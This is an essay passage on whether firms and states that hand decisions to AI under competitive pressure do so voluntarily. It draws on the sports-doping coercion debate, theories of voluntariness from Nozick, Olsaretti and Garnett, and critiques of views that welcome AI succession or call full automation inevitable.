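Fear of being conquered is a serious reason for a state to automate, but its strength depends on how likely conquest is. The United States and China are large countries with nuclear forces that could survive an attack, which makes them more like Britain after the Napoleonic Wars than like Austria. Unless AI lets one of them find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, neither can conquer the other, and a country that held back would mostly lose influence. Yet these two countries set the pace of automation. A small state bordering a hostile power has a much stronger case that it must replace its human commanders with AI, but it has hardly any effect on how fast other states automate.

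A state that coerces another into automating is more likely to be an ally than an enemy. Waltz recounts that in 1991 the American government warned its European allies against forming independent positions on defence, and soon ended French and German plans for a separate European force. Suppose such a protector tells a small ally to connect its air defences to the protector's AI command system or defend itself alone. The protector wants the ally to hand over the decisions, says so, and can make refusal very dangerous. This is a threat if the protector already owed the ally protection, for example under a treaty, and an offer if it did not.

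## The coercion argument about doping and enhancement

A protector that threatens to leave an ally to defend itself alone unless it automates is making an open demand. Sprinters who take steroids make no such demand, but other sprinters may still feel that they have to take them too. Philosophers of sport have argued since the early 1980s about whether this is coercion and whether it justifies a ban on doping. The pressure they discuss resembles what firms and states describe, and surveys give some idea of how many athletes dope.

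### Murray's argument

The bioethicist Thomas Murray made an influential case for calling it coercion in 1983. When he began his research, the literature had led him to expect athletes who resented other people's rules about their bodies. As Murray (2018) recalls in *“Natural” Talents and Dedication*, elite athletes and their coaches told him a very different story. His argument runs roughly as follows:

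1. Some drugs clearly improve performance. The athletes had no doubt that steroids and amphetamines did.
2. Tiny differences decide who wins in elite sport, so some athletes will take a drug that gives them even a small edge.
3. Once they do, a rival who stays clean faces almost certain disappointment.
4. The rival can compete clean and lose, give up competing at the level their talent and dedication deserve, or dope as well.
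5. Before anyone doped, the rival had a better option, which was to compete clean with a real chance of winning.
6. Athletes who dope therefore take an option away from those who don't want to, and permission to dope leaves the latter with less choice than a ban would.

Allowing doping affects even athletes who choose not to dope, because their chance of winning depends on what their competitors take. In the Hastings Center's *Sports Enhancement*, Murray uses this point against the claim that athletes may do what they like with their own bodies.

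In *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned* (2012), Chwang reaches a similar conclusion from athletes' preferences. He assumes that an athlete would most like to be the only one allowed to dope and would least like to be the only one banned. Between these, the athlete would prefer a ban for everyone to permission for everyone. If everyone dopes, nobody gains an advantage and everyone risks their health. Chwang calls this a positional treadmill, and thinks a league should ban doping because its athletes prefer a ban to permission for everyone.

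An athlete with these preferences would dope even if every rival were clean, so he faces a temptation and can't truthfully blame his rivals. Murray says the athletes he knows want a level playing field, which suggests that many would stay clean if the others did. These athletes have an assurance problem. Most sports probably have both kinds of athlete, and the coercion argument works only for the second kind.

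### Enhancers at work and in study

In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, warned that if an enhancer became widespread, anyone who wished to excel might need it just to keep up. The council called this "soft coercion". *Ethics of Performance Enhancement in Sport* (Foddy and Savulescu, 2007) quotes the warning, whose wording also fits offices and universities.

Suppose a law school gives its top grade to the best tenth of each class. If half the students take a stimulant and concentrate better, the rest must work harder for the same grade or take it too. The number of top grades stays the same. *The implications of Methylphenidate use by healthy medical students and doctors* (2014) compares gene doping in sport with the use of methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders, by healthy people in medicine. Health risks matter in both cases, but people agree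 far less about what counts as cheating in medicine than in sport.

One reason may be that medicine has a purpose besides ranking doctors. Murray imagines a fairly harmless drug that steadies a neurosurgeon's hand, so that her patients heal faster and have fewer complications. He thinks the ethical question would then be whether surgeons have a duty to take it. Chwang makes a similar point about musicians who calm their nerves with beta blockers. Other musicians may lose work to them, but the audience hears a better concert. Fans of elite sport, by contrast, care mainly about who wins.

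The philosopher Allen Buchanan has made this a general objection to treating enhancement as a competition for rank. Many enhancements, he argues, benefit other people as well as the user, as literacy did. If a drug helped medical researchers think more clearly, patients who never took it could gain from their discoveries. A researcher who disliked the drug might still feel pressed to take it, but a ban would deprive patients of that benefit, whereas the public loses very little when steroids are banned in sprinting.

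### Leaving, training and threats

An athlete who dislikes all of Murray's options can leave the sport. Olivier (1996), in *Drugs in sport*, replies that many professionals have given most of their lives to it and would enter the job market with little skill or experience. He thinks we can't reasonably expect them to resist the pressure. On this argument, a cyclist who left school at sixteen and has a family to support may face a forced choice, but a rower with a medical degree probably doesn't. A beginner could still choose another career, although beginners in elite sport are often children.

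Foddy and Savulescu object that hard training puts the same pressure on athletes as doping does, and nobody proposes to ban hard training. A gymnast who refuses to diet cannot succeed at the highest level, and neither can a sprinter who won't risk a stress fracture. They cite a study in which 37% of a group of female college athletes had suffered stress fractures, and another that found that 15% of Norwegian gymnasts were anorexic. Fourteen people died playing Australian Rules football between 1990 and 1999, none of them because of drugs. Foddy and Savulescu conclude that soft coercion could matter only if the drugs were substantially more harmful than the sports.

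Murray's answer is that training develops natural talent through perseverance and other qualities that people admire. Chwang concedes that training is a treadmill too, but says that fans would lose interest in untrained athletes, that athletes enjoy some of it, and that limits would be expensive to enforce. These are reasons to accept the pressure to train, but they don't show that it is weaker than the pressure to dope. The coercion argument therefore cannot justify a ban without the premise that what athletes feel pressed to do is harmful or pointless enough to be worth preventing. The governing body of American college sport applies this premise to training as well, limiting practice and games so that students have time to study.

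The philosopher Michael Veber denies that the pressure to dope is coercive. He compares it with the pressure on skateboarders to learn the McTwist, a dangerous spinning jump, in order to compete at the top. Skaters who could do it weren't threatening the others. A doper doesn't threaten a clean rival either, and would much rather the rival stayed clean, just as the first insurer to automate would have liked the others to keep their underwriters. By contrast, the officials behind East Germany's doping programme wanted swimmers to take the drugs and had power over their careers.

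Robert Simon, another philosopher of sport, agrees that athletes are not coerced, but thinks doping leaves them with an unethically constrained choice between risking their health, being uncompetitive and quitting. If Simon is right, most of Murray's argument still holds, because it depends on what athletes can no longer do and doesn't require a threat. Olivier would have to change his argument more, because he relies on the principle that sports bodies may restrict adults for their own good when their behaviour isn't fully voluntary, for instance because of coercion. He would need another reason to think the athletes' choice isn't fully voluntary.

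Foddy and Savulescu would legalise safe drugs. They argue that because the rules forbid doping, suppliers try to make drugs undetectable instead of safe, and athletes take them without medical supervision. Foddy and Savulescu would rather test athletes' health, as cycling already did when it excluded riders whose red cells made up more than half the volume of their blood, whatever the cause. Blood with that many red cells is dangerously thick. Legal drugs would also narrow the performance gap between athletes who avoid health risks and those who don't, which would reduce the pressure to take unsafe drugs.

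This would reduce the harm but leave much of the pressure. Foddy and Savulescu accept that athletes would still need drugs to remain competitive, and consider this no more coercive than needing a special diet. Chwang expects the doses to rise. Small doses of EPO, a hormone that increases red blood cells, are safe, but performance keeps improving at doses well above the safe level. Foddy and Savulescu themselves suspect that elite athletes will always find new risks to take. The health limits they propose might stop the escalation, but officials would have to enforce them, and athletes would have the same reasons to evade them as they now have to evade drug tests.

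### How many athletes dope

Athletes who dope have good reason to lie about it, so researchers use surveys that conceal whether any one athlete has admitted to doping. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret et al., 2023) describes how researchers did this at two events in 2011. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born between January and June. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they themselves had knowingly doped in the past twelve months. Only the athlete knew which question they had answered.

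The researchers could still estimate how many athletes had doped. Among 1,000 athletes, about 333 would get the harmless question, and about 167 of them would answer yes. If 458 athletes answered yes, the other 291 must have come from the roughly 667 who got the doping question. About 43.6% of that group would then have doped.

That was the original estimate for the World Championships in Athletics, and the estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 57.1%. After checking how careless or dishonest answers might have affected the results, the researchers concluded that at least 30% of athletes at the World Championships and 45% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. Official tests at the same events were positive for only 0.5% and 3.6% of athletes, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (2026).

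Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, estimated much lower rates, 21.2% and 10.6%, from a second survey at the same two events. Athletes read four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported how many of the five were true. Ulrich and colleagues think many athletes undercounted because they had to keep the total in their heads. The same method put dietary supplement use at 8.6%, although other studies of elite athletes had found about 70%.

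This is a strong reason to distrust the lower figures. But Petróczi and colleagues point out that most surveys of this type have estimated the rate of doping in elite sport at between 0 and 25%. Ulrich and colleagues reply that those surveys mostly covered less competitive events. The rate in 2011 therefore remains uncertain, and neither survey measures how many athletes dope today.

Even the 43.6% estimate implies that more than half of the athletes at the World Championships had not knowingly doped in the past year, so it would be an exaggeration to say that clean athletes could not compete at the highest level of their sport. Because the survey was anonymous, it can't show whether they finished behind the dopers. If they did, Murray's third step could still be true of medals.

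The need to earn a living doesn't explain all doping either. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* (2016) cites an anonymous survey of about 3,000 triathletes. An estimated 13.0% had used banned or illicit substances in the past year to improve their physical performance, and 15.1% had used illicit or prescription drugs to improve their concentration, memory or other mental abilities. Presumably few of them depended on winning races for their living, unlike Olivier's professionals.

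These surveys count all users, including some who would have doped whatever their rivals did. To find out how many dope because others do, researchers could adapt the experiments that economists ran on firms and AI. They could ask athletes whether they would dope in an imaginary competition where a tenth, half or nearly all of their rivals did. This would be better than telling athletes that doping is common, which might encourage some of them to dope. Researchers could ask students the same questions about stimulants. If the answers hardly changed as the share of users rose, the coercion argument would be much weaker.

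### The Enhanced Games

In May 2026 Las Vegas hosted the first Enhanced Games, a competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs and promises medical supervision. *Watching risk* (Demas, 2026) reports that only one of about 22 events produced a world record. Three winners, including the men's and women's 100-metre champions, had taken no drugs so they could stay eligible for the Olympics. Many of the others did not disclose what they had taken, so outsiders could not check whether supervision had made the drugs safer.

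Murray assumes that a clean athlete who competes against dopers will almost certainly be disappointed, but these three won. One competition is weak evidence against him, though, and the winners may simply have been more talented than the opponents the organisers managed to recruit. They also had a reason to stay clean, which was to remain eligible for competitions that ban doping. If the Olympics adopted the same rules as the Enhanced Games, a sprinter would lose that reason and might face many more opponents who doped.

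Money also attracted athletes. Murphy (2026), in *The Enhanced Games is betting big on steroids*, describes their pay as life-changing. The swimmer Hunter Armstrong says that eight members of the national team have asked how to enter the next Games (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*). Since Armstrong competed without doping, they may want the money and not the drugs.

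Demas also discusses a paper by the bioethicist Hyde, who thinks the salaries and the $1 million bonus for a record may be coercive offers, like very large payments to participants in medical research. On Nozick's account, the bonus coerces nobody, because a swimmer who declines it is no worse off than before. But if such bonuses drew the best swimmers and most of the sponsors away from ordinary competitions, the swimmers who stayed would be worse off. They would have a complaint much like Murray's, although no one had threatened them.

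### Doping as a model for AI adoption

Murray and Chwang both compare doping to an arms race. Neither mentions AI in these works, so applying their arguments to it is an analogy. The analogy fits the five insurers in one important respect, because market share, like a medal, depends on how rivals perform. The insurers that kept their underwriters lost customers to those that didn't. Once all five have automated, their shares may be much the same as before, but the directors, like Murray's athletes, can no longer compete in the old way with a real chance of success.

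But the hauliers may now pay less for insurance, while spectators gain little when every runner is slightly faster. How closely AI resembles doping therefore depends on its use. If both sides in a lawsuit let AI write ever longer briefs, neither gains on the other and the judge has more to read, which is very like doping. If an AI system finds tumours that radiologists miss, patients benefit even when every hospital has one. Murray's surgeon is a better comparison here than his athletes, and patients should welcome any competition that pushes a reluctant hospital to buy the system. Weapons are closer to doping, because an army's strength matters mostly in comparison with the enemy's.

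One of Chwang's replies is also weaker when competition produces useful output. Some athletes might know that they respond unusually well to a drug, and so prefer permission to a ban. Chwang answers that the number of prizes is fixed, so for every athlete who would win a prize only with doping, another would win it only without, and the damage to health then favours a ban. A large insurer with years of claims data may likewise know that it will gain more from AI than its rivals. But the total gain is not fixed, because automation can lower costs enough for previously uninsured hauliers to buy cover. Anyone who wants to restrict automation has to weigh those gains against the harm.

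Athletes who dope risk mainly their own health, which is why so much of the debate is about paternalism. Foddy and Savulescu think these risks may be none of our business if they are fairly low. When directors automate, they put other people's jobs and claims at risk. A government that restricts them to protect hauliers and claims handlers is therefore not being paternalistic, and in this respect the case for a rule is stronger than in sport. The directors also have a weaker excuse than a cyclist who gives in to the pressure to dope, because much of the harm they cause falls on others.

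Another difference is that an insurer can close and a cyclist can retire, but a small state with a hostile neighbour cannot withdraw from international rivalry. If the neighbour automates its forces, the argument from lost options applies more strongly to the state than to any athlete.

Sport also has leagues with authority over everyone who competes in them, which is why Chwang considers doping a trivial problem compared with pollution. The five insurers work in one country, whose government could make rules for all of them. Companies that develop AI in rival countries share no such authority, and the countries themselves are even further from having one.

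Chwang's comparison of doping with training helps to explain another reason AI is harder to limit than doping. He argues that once a league tests for a drug, it costs hardly any more to forbid the drug completely than to allow a small dose. With training, nobody wants the amount to be zero, there is no obvious point at which it becomes excessive, and a league might have to hire chaperones to enforce a limit. Rules about AI are more like limits on training. Hardly anyone would want insurers to give up software, so a regulator who wants people to stay in charge of claims has to decide how much of the work an AI system may do. Enforcing that limit would be harder than testing urine for a steroid, because inspectors would have to find out whether the employee who approves a decision has actually read the file.

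## Whether a handover made under competitive pressure is voluntary

Olivier's case for restricting athletes depends on the claim that they do not dope fully voluntarily. Directors and ministers who hand decisions to AI because their rivals do could also say that they are not acting fully voluntarily. Philosophers disagree about how to test such a claim. Robert Nozick asks whether the people who narrowed someone's options had the right to do so, while Serena Olsaretti asks whether the person acted because every alternative was unacceptable.

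### Twenty-six couples

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines twenty-six women, A to Z, and twenty-six men, A′ to Z′, who all want to marry and all rank the opposite sex in alphabetical order. A and A′ marry. B would have preferred A′, and B′ would have preferred A, but they have to settle for each other. This continues until Z and Z′ can only marry each other or stay single, though each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five. Nozick holds that they still marry voluntarily, because the others acted within their rights.

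He applies this to a worker, also called Z, who must work or starve. Z takes a job voluntarily if everyone from A to Y whose choices shaped his options acted voluntarily and within their rights. Limits set by nature do not make a choice involuntary either. A man who walks somewhere because he cannot fly unaided walks voluntarily, and by the same reasoning Aristotle's sailors threw their cargo overboard voluntarily.

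The five insurers fit this pattern. The first automated because it wanted to, and its new customers had a right to switch. Each later firm had worse options than the one before, until the fifth could only automate or close. It could have kept its underwriters and survived only if several thousand hauliers had gone on paying higher premiums, which they were entitled to refuse. By Nozick's test, all five automated voluntarily.

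Someone can agree with Nozick about the marriage example and still deny that the starving worker chooses voluntarily, because staying single does not deprive anyone of food or shelter. G. A. Cohen objected that if only wrongful limits on a person's options count as force, a justly imprisoned burglar is not forced to be in prison.

The test also makes voluntariness depend on facts the person may not know. Suppose the first insurer had trained its system on stolen claims records. The fifth firm might then be able to deny that it automated voluntarily, even though its options and its directors' reasons would be the same. In *Freedom, Force and Choice*, Olsaretti (1998) argues that a moralised definition like this one underlies libertarian defences of the market, and that Nozick's version contains fatal mistakes.

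### A desert and a fence

Colburn describes two cities that Olsaretti uses to distinguish voluntariness from freedom. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She wants to leave and is free to, since nobody would stop her, but she stays because she knows she would die on the way. She therefore does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives contentedly in a city surrounded by a wire fence that nobody can get through. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because the fence is not her reason for staying.

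To apply this test, we have to know what people believed. In Colburn's example, a bank manager, Hilda, opens the safe because she thinks a robber's gun is loaded. The gun is empty, so she could safely have refused, but she still acts non-voluntarily. The same man later threatens Grace, who has heard that his gun was empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. This time the gun is loaded, but Grace acts voluntarily. By the same reasoning, an insurer does not automate voluntarily if its directors do so because they wrongly expect bankruptcy otherwise. An insurer that automates only to earn more acts voluntarily, even if, unknown to its directors, it would otherwise have gone bankrupt. Directors can usually pay for a forecast, so they may be to blame for not knowing their firm's prospects, but Colburn treats blame for ignorance as a separate matter from whether an act is voluntary.

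The test also needs a standard for what is unacceptable. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, gives Olsaretti's example of an alternative that would leave someone without basic needs such as food, water or shelter. Colburn insists on judging each option on its own merits, so an option doesn't become unacceptable just because another is so much better that turning down the better one would be irrational.

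Colburn also discusses a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol because drinking will eventually kill him. Colburn counts the decision to stop as voluntary because one more drink probably wouldn't kill him. Many handovers happen in similarly small steps. Suppose an insurer would have to close within ten years if it never automated, but could easily survive this year without automating. Automating this year would be voluntary, but automating when it is about to run out of money might not be. Most steps in a gradual handover can therefore be voluntary even if the last one isn't.

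A non-voluntary agreement can still be binding. Bornschein points out that if courts refused to enforce contracts people signed for lack of an acceptable alternative, the very poor would find it much harder to escape poverty. A desperate insurer would have the same trouble buying a claims system on credit. Bornschein also recounts a case from the philosopher Gordon Barnes, in which a man who knows the way out of a desert lets a lost traveller follow him. The traveller has no alternative, but nobody has treated him unjustly. Olsaretti replies that the case would differ if the guide demanded ten years' work at subsistence wages, because he would then intentionally and avoidably contribute to a forced choice. A supplier that charges a desperate insurer its normal price is more like Barnes's guide than Olsaretti's.

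### Being wronged and being subject to someone's will

Garnett explains much of the disagreement by distinguishing three things we use voluntariness to judge: whether someone leads a freely chosen life, whether they should bear the consequences of what they did, and whether anyone wrongfully interfered with them. Olsaretti is mainly concerned with who should bear the consequences, whereas libertarians mainly want to show that nobody was wronged. Both can be right about the fifth insurer. Its rivals may owe it nothing, and it may still be unfair to make its employees bear all the consequences of a choice the firm could not avoid.

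Garnett similarly distinguishes coercion as a wrong against a person from coercion as a bad situation for that person to be in. The two usually occur together, but he describes a customs official who threatens to seize one of a rich traveller's many neckties unless he pays a $100 bribe. A new tie would cost $110, so the traveller pays. The official wrongs him, but the traveller could easily have refused. By contrast, a man in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000 to a buyer who is not directly responsible for his poverty. The buyer may not violate the seller's rights, but the seller is subject to the buyer's will, which makes his life worse in one respect even if he is better off overall.

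When someone does this by arranging another person's options, Garnett's account has three conditions:

1. The person believes that complying is the only way to avoid something worse than a certain threshold.
2. Someone else has acted to get them to comply, by making that belief true or by deceiving them.
3. That someone is not acting only for reasons that also move the person who complies.

The fifth insurer's directors meet at most the first condition, because no rival tried to make them automate. They may still have had a forced choice, which Garnett also considers bad for people, but they did not have to put someone else's purposes before their own.

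In a footnote, Garnett describes a husband who flies into a rage when he doesn't get his way and is too self-absorbed to notice that his wife arranges her life to avoid it. She is subject to his will, but he doesn't intend this, so he doesn't coerce her in Garnett's sense. Garnett thinks this broader idea of being subject to someone's will is useful for understanding structural oppression. Similarly, the hauliers' wish for cheap insurance explains why the fifth firm automates, whether or not they realise it. One difference is that the firm's directors are responding to thousands of people who happen to want the same thing, rather than to the moods of one person.

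### Firms, states and people who decided nothing

The table applies these ideas to a handover, assuming that the firms' competitors stay within their rights.

| Who is under pressure | Nozick's test | Olsaretti's test | Garnett's distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm facing lower profit | Voluntary | Voluntary | Neither wronged nor subject to a rival's will |
| A firm facing bankruptcy | Voluntary | Depends on what closing would do to people | Not wronged, but perhaps forced |
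| A state facing an aggressor | Not voluntary | Not voluntary if defeat would be disastrous | Wronged, but not coerced into automating |
| A state facing a rival that arms only for its own safety | Voluntary | Not voluntary if it fears a disastrous defeat | Not wronged, but perhaps forced |
| Workers and citizens who decided nothing | No choice to assess | No choice to assess | Depends on who has power over them afterwards |

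Whether a handover is voluntary is easy to judge when refusing would only lower a firm's profit. An insurer that could earn 5.5 by refusing and 6 by automating has an acceptable alternative, even if refusing would annoy its shareholders.

Whether a firm automates voluntarily when it faces bankruptcy depends on what closing would do to the people involved, because a company has no well-being of its own. In a country with decent unemployment benefits, most of them would keep their food and shelter, so a firm with wealthy owners will usually automate voluntarily even if the alternative is closing. The owner of a small firm who has pledged her house as security for its debts has a much stronger case that her choice to automate was not voluntary. Directors may say they were thinking of their staff, and Colburn does count the well-being of others whom we care for as we care for ourselves. But their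 claim is harder to believe if they save the firm by dismissing the underwriters.

Nozick's and Olsaretti's tests differ most over states. Nozick was writing about individuals, but his reasoning can be extended to governments. An aggressor has no right to invade, so a government that automates to resist one doesn't do so voluntarily. In a pure security dilemma, the rival has a right to strengthen its defences, so a government that automates out of fear does so voluntarily, however much it stands to lose. Olsaretti's test depends on what the government expects to happen if it loses, not on the rival's rights or intentions. A government that expects its people to be massacred acts non-voluntarily in both cases, whereas a nuclear power that expects to lose only influence acts voluntarily.

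A minister who could escape to a comfortable exile might still automate, only because it would be wrong to leave the population undefended. Colburn thinks purely moral reasons never make a choice non-voluntary. On this view, a strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond jumps in voluntarily, even though that is the only morally acceptable option. Olsaretti replied in 2008 that the moral character of the options should count. Her view seems better suited to governments, which are supposed to decide for other people's sake.

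Olsaretti's test has the awkward consequence that a government can make its own handover non-voluntary by exaggerating the danger, since a government that wrongly convinces itself of imminent defeat is in Hilda's position. Colburn's point about culpable ignorance applies more strongly to a government than to a bank manager with seconds to decide, because a government has intelligence services and usually has months to decide.

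The claims handler made no choice, and neither did the citizens whose government let a system decide on their benefits. Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people have no general right to a say in decisions that affect them, so being affected would not by itself entitle them to a choice. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks that the five should vote on whom she marries. An insurer could argue in the same way that whom it employs is its own business.

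This argument does not work for governments. Nozick himself says that a government, unlike a private person choosing between two cinemas, has no right to treat people as it pleases and must justify differences in treatment. A ministry that puts a machine in charge of benefits is therefore not exercising a private person's freedom to choose. It holds its power on behalf of the citizens, who cannot reverse the decision if the ministry is unable to.

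If the claims handler can afterwards find only one job, on harsh terms, she may be subject to that employer's will in Garnett's sense. He points out that a second acceptable offer would free her, but automation may make such offers rare.

### Whether humanity can have chosen

If every firm and state voluntarily handed over its own decisions to AI, some people would say that humanity had chosen the result. Nozick's argument about property might support them. He argues that if each person is entitled to what they own, the whole distribution needs no further justification, just as scientists who have explained two facts separately don't usually look for a third explanation of both together. By this reasoning, if each handover is legitimate, the overall result needs no further justification either.

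Even if that is right, it shows only that the result is legitimate, not that anyone chose it. In the marriage example, all fifty-two people end up with a spouse of their own rank. Nobody chose that pattern, although each person chose a spouse, and it would be odd to say that the group chose it. A group can choose when it has a way to reach a joint decision, as when a club votes or five firms sign an agreement. Humanity has no such procedure for deciding how much control to give AI.

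Failing to act can be a choice, as when a swimmer watches a child drown, but only for someone able to decide what to do. A scattered crowd may have no way of deciding anything. Even if all firms could have held back together, and so were not collectively unfree in Cohen's sense, it would not follow that they had jointly decided against it. To show that they had, we would need to find an occasion on which they considered the question, such as a treaty conference that rejected a limit. Even then, at most the governments at the conference would have chosen, and we would still have to ask whom they represented.

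### Those who welcome a successor

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, thinks that AI, or people whose abilities AI has augmented, will succeed humanity as we know it. He gave his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*):

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
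2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Living things copy themselves without understanding how their minds work, and Sutton sees the move from them to designed intelligence as one of the great stages of the universe. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urges people to meet this change with courage and pride, and prefers decentralised cooperation to central control based on fear. He also told Patel that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments, and that we should want change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

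The fourth step is only a tendency, and it has many exceptions in human societies, where the cleverest people seldom govern. The first step is true, but it doesn't show that countries can't agree on a particular limit. They haven't agreed on how to run the world, yet they have so far refrained from cloning people. The first step also makes it hard to see how humanity could consent to its own succession. If nobody can speak for humanity, "voluntary" has to mean that individuals accept the change one by one.

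A handover can be voluntary even if succession is inevitable, just as Wendy stays voluntarily in a city she can't leave. People who welcomed AI successors would be in her position. A commenter on the essay *Alignment and succession* imagines someone who finds an AI so compassionate and intelligent that they want it as their descendant instead of children. That choice could be voluntary on both tests. But people who dislike the change and go along with it because they can't earn a living otherwise are in Daisy's position. Sutton does not explain what would happen to those who refuse.

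Contentment doesn't always show that a choice was voluntary either. Garnett mentions that people can also subject others to their will by using manipulation or indoctrination to shape what those others want. If Wendy's guards had drugged her to like the city, her contentment would mean little. In the interview, Patel raised another difficulty. A Russian tired of the tsar in the 1900s would have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it, but people who accept succession today cannot know what will succeed them.

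Daniel Faggella, who founded the research firm Emerj, thinks the purpose of building artificial general intelligence should be to create what he calls a worthy successor. He defines this as an entity that is more capable, more intelligent, better able to survive and therefore more morally valuable "than all of humanity" (TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*). On his podcast he asks which intelligences "deserve to steer the future" after humans (Faggella, in *Joscha Bach*). The astronomer Martin Rees appeared in an episode whose title suggests that people should step aside for AIs if they are conscious.

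An AI could be worthy of power without having received it by consent. A surgeon may be far better than I am at choosing my treatment, but still needs my permission to operate. Faggella could answer that moral value on such a scale outweighs permission. He would still have a strong reason to oppose a handover under competitive pressure, because firms in a price war will choose the system that cuts costs, not the one with the greatest moral value. To select a worthy successor, people would need time to compare candidates and the ability to turn one down. Anyone who shares his aim should therefore want the handover to be voluntary for the people making it, even if they don't value consent in itself.

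### Those who say the course is fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to speed up the automation of work, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people have little choice about handing work over to AI. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to the captain of a ship. Barriers can delay the water but can't keep it out of the valley. They argue that AI agents that fully replace workers will be so useful that someone will build them, and that a company like theirs can therefore only decide whether to speed this up or leave it to somebody else.

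Their main evidence is that inventions appear once the conditions for them exist. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical device. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

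This is good evidence that somebody would have invented the telephone, but much weaker evidence about who would control it. The British state took over nearly all the country's telephone service in 1912, while a private company ran most of the American network. Whether a handover to AI happens depends on what machines can do, but also on laws, contracts and whether firms keep training underwriters. Even if somebody is bound to invent a machine that can settle insurance claims, it may not be inevitable that people lose the power to overrule it.

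Barnett and colleagues also cite failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchs could not contain the printing press, Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from reaching other countries, and the United States gave up its limits on strong encryption in the 1990s. But these governments were trying to hold back something that people elsewhere were free to develop or copy, so the examples show how hard unilateral control is, not what would happen if all the main producers accepted the same limit. Nuclear weapons support the argument better, because several states built them despite international efforts to stop their spread, although most states still have none.

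They concede that human cloning looks like a genuine exception, but reply that it would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. Their claim therefore applies only to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages, which is a small group from which to derive a law of history. A rebuttal on the Cosmos Institute's blog says their belief is closer to faith than to law, and points out that people have steered technology before.

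Even if they are right that full automation will come eventually, their decision to hasten it could still be voluntary. They call full automation desirable and are hiring engineers to accelerate it, so they are not acting for lack of an acceptable alternative. They also accept that delay is possible. A delay of twenty years would let many claims handlers reach retirement and give citizens time to vote on which decisions should stay with people. The claim that the course is fixed is therefore weakest on timing, which companies like theirs decide.

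### Those who say consent is missing

*Alignment and succession*, first published on the blog No Set Gauge, argues against giving up control, even to something better. The essay distinguishes a future that AI systems steer from one in which they have replaced humans as the beings whose experiences matter. It argues that people are entitled to protect themselves and keep their power even if somebody has proved that another arrangement would be "more optimal". It adds that the matter would not be settled if people later came to prefer that arrangement. A man who is force-fed fentanyl may go on choosing it, but this doesn't show that it was good for him.

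One could argue that a handover under severe pressure is invalid because it lacks valid consent. On this view, people have a claim to steer their own lives and societies that only their consent can end, and consent doesn't count if they give it because every alternative is unacceptable.

The last premise is too strong. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative, but her consent is enough for the surgeon to operate. The same would be true of a small country that accepts an ally's AI defence system because it would otherwise be overrun.

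A commenter on the essay objects instead that people could gradually lose their power without anyone violating their property rights. On Nozick's test, they would have no complaint. But the test leaves out political power, which nobody owns. A minister does not own the authority to decide on benefits, so she cannot give it away as a shopkeeper can sell his shop. Citizens can complain about losing their say over the state even if every contract that led to it was valid.

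The argument is much stronger when it concerns people who never consented. Directors agreed to the claims system and ministers agreed to the benefits system, but the hauliers, the claims handlers and most citizens agreed to neither, and people not yet born could not have. This objection does not depend on competition, because it would also apply if a government with no rivals put AI in charge to save money.

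How much consent a handover needs also depends on whether people can reverse it. Bornschein notes that a worker who can quit at any time is not locked into an agreement, so accepting such a job for lack of alternatives binds her to very little. The directors who first let a machine quote premiums could have switched it off the next day. If they had kept enough underwriters to preserve that option, the hauliers and staff could have objected later and had the decision reversed. After ten years without underwriters, a new board that disagrees with the decision cannot reverse it.

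## Who is responsible when everyone was under pressure

A new board that cannot undo its predecessors' decision may still want to know who is to blame for it. The old directors will say their rivals left them no choice, and most of those rivals will say the same. If every such excuse were valid, nobody would be to blame for an outcome that all five boards had wanted to avoid.

### How much pressure excuses

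Someone with an excuse has done wrong but deserves less blame for it than usual. Pressure is a stronger excuse when refusing would have had worse consequences for them, and a weaker one when the act did more harm.

Lost profit excuses very little. Hardly anyone will need an excuse from an insurer's directors if its new system makes callers wait ten minutes longer. But if the system wrongly rejects hauliers' claims, the firm is keeping money it owes them, and it can't defend this by saying it would otherwise have earned less.

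The threat of bankruptcy excuses more, because people lose their jobs and savings when a firm fails. It might excuse dismissing the underwriters at shorter notice than they deserved, if this saved everyone else's job. It would not excuse ruining a haulier with two lorries by wrongly rejecting his claim, because his business matters as much to him as the insurer does to its owners.

Of all competitive pressures, the threat of conquest is the strongest excuse for handing control to AI. Suppose a small state lets an AI system fire its air defences because human operators would be too slow to stop an invasion, and the system shoots down one of the state's own transport planes. Few people would judge the government harshly. But the excuse is much weaker when the danger falls on people outside the conflict. If a country of five million automated its nuclear missiles, and this added a one in a thousand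 chance of an accidental war that would kill 500 million people, the expected toll would be 500,000 deaths, nearly all of them among foreigners.

In all three cases, the strength of the excuse also depends on how likely the loss was and whether the decision-makers looked for another way to avoid it. A board that saw a 5% chance of bankruptcy and never asked its bank for more time has a weak excuse.

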